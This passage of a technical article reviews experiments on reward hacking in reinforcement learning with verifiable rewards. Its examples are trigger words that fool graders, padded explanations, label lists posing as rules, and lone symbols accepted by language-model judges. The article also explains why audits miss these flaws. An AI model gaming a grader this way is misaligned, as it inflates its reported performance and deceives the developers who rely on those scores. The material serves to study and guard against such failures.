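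The fall from 23 right answers to 16 is also uncertain. If we treat the two sets of outputs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about ten percentage points. The experimenter read the responses that had gone from right to wrong and found mostly small mistakes, such as a wrong multiplication or a forgotten percentage, and no apparent attempts to exploit the grader. Since the last-number grader rarely accepted wrong answers, a verifier exploit is an unlikely explanation.

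The judge's unchanged 0.460 in the second lenient run has the same weakness. Training can make a policy sample good answers more often without changing its most probable answer, and the experimenter suggests that something like this happened. Sampled accuracy could then truly rise while greedy accuracy stayed the same. Isolating the grader's effect would have required the judge to mark the sampled outputs as well.

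### The case for sharing a grader

The main reason to keep the grader fixed is to make scores comparable. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated widely cited models with the same verifier, matched sampling budgets and aligned versions of the datasets. On AIME 2024, the published and reproduced scores differed by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and by 6.14 for Polaris-7B. Some of the published figures averaged many samples per problem, and prompts and dataset versions also varied. Changing the grader would add another sizable source of confusion. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting answers alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

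Replacing a rule-based grader with a language model for the test can also make the results less stable. Tu and colleagues warn that minor changes, such as the order of the options given to a language-model judge, can change scores by as much as the gains papers report. They recommend grading with programs wherever programs are adequate, and stress-testing any judge used elsewhere.

The argument from comparability is weak because the same grader's error rate differs between policies, as in the 1,000-item example. Matching the budget, prompt and verifier would not remove this difference. The problem is worse when the policies were trained on different graders, since whichever grader is used for the test may give an advantage to the policy that learned to satisfy it. The GSM8K experimenter used a separate judge for this reason.

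Using the same grader for training and testing also makes it much easier to measure generalisation. With different graders, a gap between the training and test scores could reflect memorisation or merely a stricter grader. This is a good reason to keep the training grader's score on the test, but not to leave out a second grader's score on the same responses.

Grading time matters less for a test than for training. One hybrid grader that Gupta and Joshi discuss made training take 25.7% longer for a gain of 2.3 points, but a test needs far fewer verdicts. verl's GSM8K example draws 256 problems per step and validates every ten steps. With eight responses per problem, ten steps would produce 20,480 responses to grade, compared with 1,319 for one pass through the GSM8K test set. An accurate but slow grader may even be more useful for testing than as a source of reward. xVerify, a trained grader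 that is far more accurate than Math-Verify, improved training results by only 0.8 points when it replaced Math-Verify as the reward.

Using the training grader for the held-out test does little harm if the grader almost never accepts wrong answers. The score can be inflated by at most the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted, which equals (1 − precision) × measured accuracy. If a rule-based mathematics grader has a precision of 0.99 and gives a model a score of 72%, that score is at most 0.7 points too high. Such graders usually reject a larger share of responses that are right, so their scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

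The limit holds only if the precision comes from the current policy's responses. In the 1,000-item example, using the precision from before training (98.0%) would limit the inflation in the final score to 1.4 points, but the actual inflation is 12 points.

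## Experiments in which the true score is known

A developer cannot find out how far a score is from the true score by studying the training run more closely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that if the grader accepts all right answers, even a complete record of every prompt, response, verdict and gradient looks the same whether every accepted response is right or some are wrong. This is because correctness affects the record only through the verdicts.

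Some researchers build tasks with two graders. A faulty grader determines the reward, and an oracle, which is correct by construction, marks the same responses without affecting training. This works only where a program can compute the true score, so the tasks are artificial.

### Decimal sums with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can generate and solve in unlimited numbers. They chose the difficulty so that two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, would start at about 20% accuracy and reach about 90% when trained with a clean grader. They trained each model for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each of 64 problems per step. Every step used new problems, so the training reward was always computed on problems the policy had not seen.

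They then planted errors in the exact grader. One version accepted answers close to the correct one. The sum above equals 79.637, so with a tolerance of 10%, any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6 earned the full reward. Another version accepted every response that contained a certain word, whatever its answer. For comparison, some graders made random mistakes, and others rejected correct answers written in a common format.

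After training, the exact grader marked 16 responses to each of 500 fresh problems. The table shows the share that were right.

| What the training grader did | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Marked everything correctly | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
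| Rejected right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepted any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random grading mistakes mostly slowed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict, although one OLMo run was still 13.5 points behind at the end. Consistently rejecting a format did little harm because the policy could switch to another. Even a grader that rejected every right answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused language-detection errors.

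Consistently accepting wrong answers was much worse. With the near-miss graders, the false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50, because the policy had learned to give roughly correct answers, which earned the reward almost every time. When all four responses to a problem pass, the update has no difference in reward to learn from, so learning stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The training grader then accepted almost everything, so with the 10% tolerance, measured accuracy was about 30 points too high for Qwen and 45 for OLMo.

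The "python" grader caused a collapse in which the policy began to write Python code followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054. The training grader accepted this too, so nobody could use its score to tell whether a run had collapsed, plateaued or succeeded.

A plateau is much harder to detect than a collapse, which anyone can spot by reading a few responses and seeing that the arithmetic is nonsense. With the 10% tolerance, Qwen's true accuracy rose from 20.6% to 69.2%, so a reader would find mostly sound work, and even an exact test before and after training would show a large gain. That test would not show that a clean grader would have produced a further 16 points for Qwen and 39 for OLMo.

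Much of Qwen's gain may have come from training making the policy less erratic. Its starting accuracy of 20.6% was measured at temperature 1, the setting used in training. At 0.6, where the model sticks more closely to its likeliest tokens, the untrained Qwen already gets 53.3% right. The untrained OLMo reaches only 28.3% at the lower temperature, so more of its rise to 54.3% seems to be real learning. But although training with the 10% tolerance raised OLMo's average accuracy, it lowered the share of problems that OLMo solved at least once in 16 attempts from 75.8% to 70.4%. Clean training raised that share to 96.2%.

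The main pattern held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it was less stable in other settings. Under Dr. GRPO, accuracy with a near-miss grader stayed level until about step 200, then slipped as the policy produced more answers that were close but wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, collapsed with near-miss graders at every tolerance except the smallest, one part in 10,000, where it plateaued. The real grader that Xin audited uses that same tolerance. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already give nearly correct answers, so accepting them provided little training signal for improvement.

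### Why one trigger is harmless and another ruinous

The words "Certainly" and "python" trigger the same error, so the difference between 64.3% and 0.6% must come from what else the policy does when it uses them. When the policy opens with "Certainly", it then works through the sum as usual, but when it uses "python", it changes its whole style of answering and pretends to run code.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger. The exact grader marks the untrained model's responses, and each one gets its usual advantage relative to the others for the same problem. The conditional advantage is the average over the responses that contain the trigger:

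C(t) = (sum of exact advantages of responses containing t) / (number of such responses)

Suppose two of four responses are right, so right ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If it appears in one right response and both wrong ones, it is about −0.33. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest.

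The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training. To study both factors, the researchers searched 10,240 OLMo responses for three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about as many with a negative one. In each run, the grader accepted any response containing the chosen phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the result.

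| Trigger phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with good work led to plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because training on right answers made them more common anyway. Phrases associated with bad work could be ruinous or harmless. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as frequent, and the policy stopped using it before the faulty reward could reinforce it. The boundary between harmless and ruinous is approximate, because each phrase had only one run and 18 runs hit a time limit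 before reaching their planned 300 steps.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a similar dependence on the starting mix in a small simulation without a language model. The simulation kept the grader the same and varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, true accuracy rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. True accuracy here is the acceptance rate times the share of accepted responses that are right. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the wrong share grows from 10% to 40%, true accuracy rises from 45% to 48%. If the wrong share reaches 50%, true accuracy drops to 40%. A run can therefore pass through a hidden phase in which acceptance and true accuracy both rise, before true accuracy starts to fall.

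A grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how well the policy will perform afterwards. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the near-miss interval so that the grader accepted only answers above the true value, or only answers below it. This grader made fewer mistakes at first, yet the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo. The middle of a symmetric interval is the true value, but the middle of a one-sided interval is too high or too low, so a policy that aims for it is pulled towards overestimating or underestimating.

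How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word.

When the exact grader was used for one step in ten, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then accepted every answer and provided no training signal, so the policy learned only from the steps with the exact grader.

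Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining these outcomes than for predicting them in practice, because computing it requires exact marks and a guess at the trigger. A developer who had both would probably repair the grader instead.

### Explanations padded with irrelevant reasons

Unlike a sum, an explanation can be partly right, which gives a policy other ways to satisfy a lenient grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of access-control decisions. Rules determine whether an AI agent may, for example, send an email, based on ten features such as the user's role, the login level and whether the message contains passwords. A program can check all 124,416 possible combinations of these features.

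The program can therefore find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. This is a set of features that determines the outcome regardless of the other features, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed from it. For example, if the rules block every message that contains passwords and goes to a public address, those two features are a minimal sufficient reason for blocking a message.

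The policy, Qwen3-4B, saw the situation, the rules and the decision, and wrote a short explanation. The exact grader gave it a score based on two quantities:

- Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason.
- Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, counted for whichever reason it covers best.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

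The lenient grader scored only how fully the cited features determined the decision. Research on explanations often uses this measure, but its weakness is that citing all ten features always determines the decision.

Before reinforcement learning, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 cases from rule sets held out of training. After 150 training steps with the exact grader, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. With the lenient grader, it fell to 0.667 and 0.639. In the run that fell to 0.667, the lenient grader's score on the same cases was 0.940.

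The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from the last step cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8, or 0.375, and with full recall the exact score was 2 × 0.375 × 1/1.375, or 0.55. The lenient grader gave it 1.00. The explanations also became slightly shorter, so a check on length would not have caught the padding.

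In Egashira and colleagues' terms, this is a mild collapse, because the true score ended below its starting point. It would be hard to notice, though, because the explanations were fluent and cited features that appeared in the case, and the true score fell by only 6 to 9 points. How easily a failure is noticed depends at least as much on the size of the change in the true score as on its direction.

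A second lenient grader, which measured recall and ignored precision, had a similar effect, reporting 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. A grader that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision gave everything full marks almost immediately, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A language model used as a judge did no measurable harm in its single run, which ended at 0.865.

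### How a correct aggregate score hid the padding

Arunkumar and colleagues then tested the trained models on five real, publicly available rule sets that none of the models had seen. They scored each explanation with the exact oracle instead of the lenient grader, after another language model had identified which features the explanation cited.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
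| Untrained | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| Supervised training only | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.746 |
| Exact reward, first run | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.740 |
| Exact reward, second run | 0.750 | 0.804 | 0.745 |
| Lenient reward | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 |

The model that had learned to pad ranked first. It still padded, citing nearly every feature, so it missed almost none that mattered. Its recall was 0.965, 16.5 points above the untrained model's. Precision was only 1.5 points lower, though citing so many features should have reduced it more. F1 combines recall and precision, so the large gain outweighed the small loss.

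Padding probably carried little penalty because real rule sets are small. The five had between three and ten features, and two of them had only three. If two of three features matter, an explanation that cites only one of those two has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Citing all three features lowers precision to 0.67 but raises recall to 1, so F1 rises to 0.80. If three of ten features matter, citing all ten gives a precision of 0.3 and an F1 of only 0.46. Padding can therefore raise the score on a small task even though it lowers the score on the larger training task.

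Averaging over the five rule sets concealed more. The padding model had the highest average because it did reasonably well on every set, although it had the best F1 on only one and the best precision on none.

The ranking is weak evidence, because with 80 cases the confidence intervals for F1 all overlap. The only clear difference from the untrained model is in recall. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the result as damage that survived the move to real rules, but the padding model's precision was practically the same as that of the model its training started from. The test shows that the habit transferred and that F1 didn't reveal it, but not that the explanations of real decisions got worse.

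### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote their training code in a different framework and repeated the comparison between lenient and exact rewards ten times, across eight configurations that varied the base model and other settings. They define damage as the exact run's final true score minus the lenient run's. Damage averaged 0.218 in the original experiment and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the repetitions. It was positive in all ten repetitions and exceeded two standard errors in seven. A positive value means only that the lenient run ended with a lower true score than the exact run, which could also happen if the lenient run's true score had plateaued.

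They had preregistered several possible explanations for the smaller effect, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, but none accounted for it. One prediction held. On Phi-3.5-mini, the damage from the lenient grader was almost zero (0.017) when the model began with little supervised training, and 0.087 when it began with more. A policy apparently has to be fairly competent before it can exploit this flaw.

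Only the direction of the effect held up. In every repetition, the lenient grader overstated the true score, by 0.14 to 0.24, and the policy trained with it cited more features than the policy trained on the exact reward.

A formula for predicting the damage from a grader's selection error fared worse. The researchers measured this error before any training by writing explanations of known quality and counting how often the grader preferred the worse of two. It was 0.208 for the lenient grader and 0.504, no better than chance, for the one that checked only the decision. In the original runs, damage grew with selection error, and it grew faster for graders that scored too generously than for those that scored too harshly. For the first repetition, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the lenient grader, but the actual damage was 0.084.

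This kind of test is still useful for comparing graders, and it measures something more relevant than an overall error rate does. But it revealed the padding problem because someone had thought to include explanations that cite every feature. It would probably not have revealed a trigger like "python" unless someone had already suspected it.

An attempt to train on real rule sets was inconclusive. The untrained model already scored 0.759, and even the exact grader gave all responses in a group the same score in 85 of 150 steps. No grader did measurable damage in this experiment. The largest models in the study had about 4 billion parameters, because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit in memory.

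### Lists in place of rules

Helff and colleagues studied a flaw that arose from the task itself rather than one planted for the experiment. Their train puzzles require a general rule, but the same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing an answer with a stored solution does not work well. The ordinary grader therefore checks only how the answer labels the given trains, and an answer that just lists those labels, without stating a rule, also passes.

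Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. When the stricter grader renames them t1 and t2, a rule about red cars still sorts them correctly. The list "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" fails because it uses the old names.

Helff and colleagues call the renamed puzzle isomorphic, meaning that it has the same structure as the original. The check needs only the model's original answer, so it works for commercial models whose inner workings are secret. It also catches lists disguised as rules, such as one GPT-5 wrote whose conditions named individual cars one after another.

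The stricter grader does not catch every exploit. A model could describe each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and lengths, and this answer would still pass after the renaming without capturing the general rule.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, including 250 in the hardest group. The last column below is the sum of real solutions and shortcuts, which approximates the score the ordinary grader would have reported for that group.

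| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts out of 250 | Score with the ordinary grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |

The ordinary grader would have scored the smallest GPT-5 model far above the largest, although the smallest found a real rule in only 3% of cases. With more time to reason, GPT-5-mini solved far more puzzles properly but also took more shortcuts. Over all 1,000 puzzles, its shortcuts rose from none at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

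GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the chat version of GPT-5 and three Ministral models took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. The comparison supports this only loosely, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and the Ministral models wrote syntactically valid answers only about half the time, which left fewer chances for a shortcut to pass. RLVR also does not always produce shortcuts. The 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3 took none, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

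A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, using the ordinary grader to reward one and the stricter grader to reward the other. Both graders scored the responses in both runs. In the run rewarded by the ordinary grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run rewarded by the stricter grader, the gap stayed close to zero.

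This plateau came much later than the one in the arithmetic experiment, where the false-positive rate was near its maximum by step 50. A developer who compared the two graders at step 200 would have found that they agreed and might reasonably have stopped checking.

### Cause and frequency

The two OLMo runs differed only in the grader that determined the reward, so the grader is the natural explanation for the gap. The arithmetic experiments support the same inference with more runs. Comparisons of released models can't isolate the grader's effect, because they also differ in size, data and training length.

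These experiments are limited because the researchers chose which flaws the policy would meet. Egashira and colleagues deliberately chose phrases that occurred in at least 5% of responses, and their word-based graders accepted any answer once the word appeared. Few real graders are likely to have a flaw that responses trigger so often and that lets any answer pass. The graders for explanations and logic puzzles are closer to ordinary practice, but their flaws still let a policy earn full marks by a simple method that works on every problem. The share of runs that plateaued or collapsed in these studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

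The narrow choice of models also limits the evidence. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that few trained anything larger than 32 billion parameters. The choice of model clearly affects the results. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the grader that ruined two other models did not harm the instruction-tuned Qwen, because that model never wrote the word "python" during training. Estimating how common such exploits are requires graders with natural errors, like those in the mathematics and programming experiments that follow.

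## Mathematics training runs marked by a second grader

Ordinary mathematics problems don't come with an oracle, so researchers have to check a training run with a second grader that is more reliable than the one that determines the reward but still makes some mistakes. Huang and colleagues did this for several runs, one of which collapsed. They first published the results as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025) and revised them in 2026. One corrected score changes how the collapsed run compares with the others.

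### One policy and five graders

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, on the DeepScaleR set of mathematics problems. Each iteration used 1,024 problems and 8,192 responses. In one run, Math-Verify was the only grader. In the hybrid runs, a small language model rechecked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, most of which were wrong.

Three language models with 1.5 billion parameters took this role in separate runs:

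- R1-Distill (in full, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) is a general reasoning model with no special training as a grader.
- General-verifier is a grader that other researchers had trained on questions from many subjects.
- R1-Distill-Verifier is Huang and colleagues' own refinement of R1-Distill. GPT-4o judged a larger model's answers to 1,000 problems, R1-Distill produced judgements too, and the researchers then trained R1-Distill on about 20,000 judgements that matched GPT-4o's. They wanted its reasoning to be shorter and more focused.

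The revised paper adds a run with xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning.

The reference grader was GPT-4o, whose verdicts agreed with those of human annotators at a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. At each saved checkpoint, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from the training data, generated responses and had GPT-4o mark them. Memorising training problems raises the scores from both GPT-4o and the training grader, so a large gap between the two scores points to errors by the training grader.

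One chart caption describes the reference marks as "combining with GPT-4o", which suggests that Math-Verify may have marked the easy cases here too. If so, the comparison could not detect wrong answers that Math-Verify accepted. There are probably few of these, because Math-Verify has high precision.

### The split at iteration 450

With R1-Distill-Verifier in the hybrid, the training reward and GPT-4o's marks stayed close until about iteration 450, when the policy had generated about 3.7 million responses. Then the training reward surged while GPT-4o's marks did not. Towards the end, GPT-4o's marks fell steeply, benchmark accuracy dropped, and the run collapsed. The two scores stayed close throughout the runs that used Math-Verify alone, R1-Distill or general-verifier.

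Most of the accepted wrong answers were either a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered with only a symbol. In its written reasoning, the grader treated the symbol as notation around the number 0.3, which appeared only in the reference answer, and concluded that the two were equivalent. A language model that sees the right answer while grading can, in effect, fill in an answer missing from the response.

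Anyone who read a few responses late in this run would have noticed the problem, but the training reward alone would have looked like a breakthrough. GPT-4o's marks may have been somewhat too high after they diverged from the training reward, because GPT-4o also accepts some responses of this kind.

The exploit also appeared outside DeepScaleR. On Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, average benchmark accuracy dropped from 58.7 to 55.5 when Huang and colleagues used R1-Distill-Verifier. They also found exploitation on a set of general science questions. This makes it harder to choose a grader, because rules alone do worst on science, where a hybrid grader improved the trained policy by 3.6 points.

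### What a best-checkpoint score can conceal

Huang and colleagues compared the runs by their best checkpoints on six benchmarks. The table shows three versions of the average.

| Training grader | Rules, AMC sampled once | Rules, AMC sampled 32 times | GPT-4o, AMC sampled 32 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (untrained model) | 39.8 | 41.0 | 43.7 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.1 | 55.0 | 58.4 |
| Hybrid with R1-Distill | 58.3 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
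| Hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier | 58.1 | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Hybrid with general-verifier | 57.8 | 57.0 | 59.2 |

The left column comes from *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. The run that later collapsed is second in that column, only 0.2 points behind the best. Much of its score came from AMC 2023, a competition with a few dozen problems, on which the policy scored 77.5 with one response per problem. When Huang and colleagues averaged 32 responses per problem for the revision, the score fell to 62.2. The run's other five benchmark scores are the same in both versions, so AMC accounts for the whole drop in its average from 58.1 to 55.6. Picking the best of many checkpoints makes this kind of luck more likely, because a lucky test result improves a checkpoint's chance of being picked.

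Even the corrected 55.6 is well above the untrained model's 41.0 and slightly above the 55.0 from Math-Verify alone, so it doesn't reveal a collapse. The results table doesn't show when each best checkpoint occurred, but benchmark accuracy in this run dropped after the split, so the best checkpoint most likely came before it or close to it. The score would then describe a policy that had learned a good deal of mathematics and did not yet rely on the exploit. That checkpoint would be usable, but the one with the highest training reward would probably be broken. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and a trusted grader's score next to the training reward.

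The collapse showed up in the benchmark scores because a rule-based grader marked the answers, and such a grader almost never accepts a stray symbol or random characters as a mathematical answer.

However, rules also reject right answers in unfamiliar forms, and this can distort the comparison between runs. The clearest case is Minerva Math, one of the six benchmarks:

| Minerva Math score | By the rules | By GPT-4o |
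| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| Trained with Math-Verify alone | 37.5 | 53.3 |
| Trained with R1-Distill-Verifier | 40.4 | 47.1 |

The policy trained with R1-Distill-Verifier gained 14.7 points and finished ahead under rule-based grading, but gained 8.1 points and finished 6.2 points behind under GPT-4o's grading. GPT-4o may accept too many wrong answers on this benchmark, so its ranking isn't necessarily right.

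The right-hand column of the first table extends this to all six benchmarks, using the published GPT-4o marks but substituting the steadier AMC scores. This seems reasonable because GPT-4o and the rules had agreed exactly on every model's AMC score. On these figures, even the best checkpoint of the run that later collapsed is a point worse than training with Math-Verify alone, while the other two hybrids are still about one point better. Differences this small could easily be noise, but the apparent advantage of R1-Distill-Verifier disappears under either correction.

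### Why accuracy before training gave no warning

Before training, R1-Distill-Verifier looked better than the original R1-Distill. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.62, compared with 0.68 and 0.49 for the original. The next table shows how each language model did when combined with Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers to DeepScaleR problems, and how often each accepted fake answers by itself.

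| Language model | Precision of the hybrid | Recall of the hybrid | Fake answers accepted | Exploited in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill | 98.6% | 96.8% | 12.3% | no |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 98.3% | 97.3% | 18.8% | yes |
| General-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 7.7% | no |
| xVerify-3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 0.4% | no |

A developer looking at the precision column would have no reason to expect one hybrid to fail and the others to keep working. When the grader accepts about half of all responses, a precision of 98.3% inflates the score by less than one point.

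The fixed set could not have revealed the exploit because its answers were another model's attempts to solve the problems, and such attempts rarely consist of a stray symbol. That model was a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill. R1-Distill-Verifier had the same weakness because it was also trained to judge a larger model's attempts at real problems.

Training also tests a grader on far more responses than any audit does. Suppose that one response in 100,000 triggers a flaw in the grader. An audit of a few thousand responses would probably miss it, but at 8,192 responses per iteration, the policy would produce one about every 12 iterations. On a hard problem where the other seven responses fail, GRPO would give that response the largest possible advantage.

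The exploit doesn't have to work every time. In Huang and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Verifier accepted single symbols 29.5% of the time. On a problem the policy solves half the time, writing a symbol would earn less reward than trying to solve it, so training would discourage the exploit. On a problem the policy solves one time in twenty, writing a symbol would earn about six times as much reward as trying. The later surge in reward suggests that the policy found variants, or problems, for which the acceptance rate was much higher.

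### Why one weak grader failed and another did not

Testing graders on fake answers is more informative than measuring their accuracy on honest ones. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems from DeepScaleR and paired each with 13 kinds of fake answer, such as random characters or a bare claim to be correct. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted more of these than the three other graders in the table, and it was the one the policy exploited.

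The individual acceptance rates match the training results less well. The original R1-Distill accepted 23.6% of single symbols and 20.8% of random strings, but there was no sign of exploitation in its training run. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted only 10.6% of random strings, about half R1-Distill's rate, but random strings were one of the two main exploits in its run.

Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit R1-Distill. This isn't very convincing for a one-symbol answer, which takes no skill to write, although the policy does have to find it by chance.

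R1-Distill may have been safer partly because its prompt, the one used for graders without special training, included a sentence instructing it to reject nonsense such as a random string. The prompt for trained graders included the original question but left out this warning, and the published examples from the exploited run show the version without it. The warning can't fully explain the difference, since general-verifier didn't have it either and its run showed no exploitation.

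The prompt might also help explain why tests of the same grader disagree so much. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' fake answers, but 66.8% in the test Gupta and Joshi cite, which used single symbols and stock phrases. The two sets of fake answers only partly overlap, but a grader's result may not hold for prompts and settings other than those tested.

Chance could also explain the difference, because the comparison appears to rest on one run per grader. In a different experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed under a language-model judge that gave only accept-or-reject verdicts. If R1-Distill carried a similar risk, a single run would avoid collapse about half the time. The collapse under R1-Distill-Verifier shows that this grader can fail, but one run without a collapse is weak evidence that another grader is safe.

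A developer can rule out bad judges by measuring their accuracy on honest answers before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But the developer can't use this accuracy to identify which of several good judges has a flaw that the policy will find.

### Direct verdicts and written reasoning

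The xVerify-3B run is the best evidence that a language model can grade answers during training without trouble. Huang and colleagues published both scores for seven checkpoints, including two at or after the iteration where the scores diverged in the other run.

| Iteration | Training reward | GPT-4o's marks | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 15.2 |
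| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 18.6 |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 17.2 |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 16.2 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 19.3 |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 21.7 |

The training reward is always slightly higher than GPT-4o's score, but the gap never reaches 0.004 and doesn't grow after iteration 250. If GPT-4o's marks are correct, xVerify accepted a few more wrong answers than it rejected right ones. Separate samples of responses would have produced larger differences by chance, so the two graders almost certainly marked the same responses. The AIME score fluctuates in the middle of the run but ends at its highest value. An exploit could still have appeared with more training, as one did in the train puzzles after 250 steps of close agreement.

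Huang and colleagues attribute xVerify's resistance to its verdict-only output. A grader that writes out its reasoning first produces a long text that an odd answer can steer, as the lone symbol did. They also suggest that training a grader only to judge answers right or wrong teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of a response.

ByteDance reached nearly the opposite conclusion for a much larger policy, with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active at a time. Its technical report, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), describes two language-model graders for problems with definite answers, mostly in mathematics. Seed-Verifier compares the policy's answer with the reference answer and returns yes or no. Seed-Thinking-Verifier first writes out a detailed comparison, and ByteDance trained it to judge answers alongside other mathematical reasoning tasks. ByteDance lists three major problems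 with Seed-Verifier: reward hacking, inconsistent verdicts (for example, on whether 2¹⁹ equals 524,288), and failures on unusual cases. It says that the written reasoning in Seed-Thinking-Verifier makes reward hacking harder.

On the training data, Seed-Verifier was more than 98% accurate and Seed-Thinking-Verifier more than 99%. On 456 human-labelled answers, Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%. The second comparison exaggerates the difference, because ByteDance chose those answers from cases that Seed-Verifier could not handle reliably. *Seed1.5-Thinking* is evidence that a large laboratory took the problem seriously enough to build a grader that uses more compute. But it gives no count of exploited answers and doesn't compare the two graders' scores during training, so it doesn't show how often the policy exploited the old grader or whether the new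 one stopped it.

The disagreement may have more to do with size and training than with written reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the R1-Distill models all reason before giving a verdict, but the share of fake answers they accepted fell from 12.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.6% at 14 billion and 1.8% at 32 billion. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%, ten times as many as the general version, so its skill at mathematics didn't protect it. xVerify was also trained on about 190,000 examples, and R1-Distill-Verifier on 20,000. Nobody in these studies trained two graders of the same size on the same data, one with reasoning and one without, so the effect of reasoning is still unclear.

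### Graders that score steps or count votes

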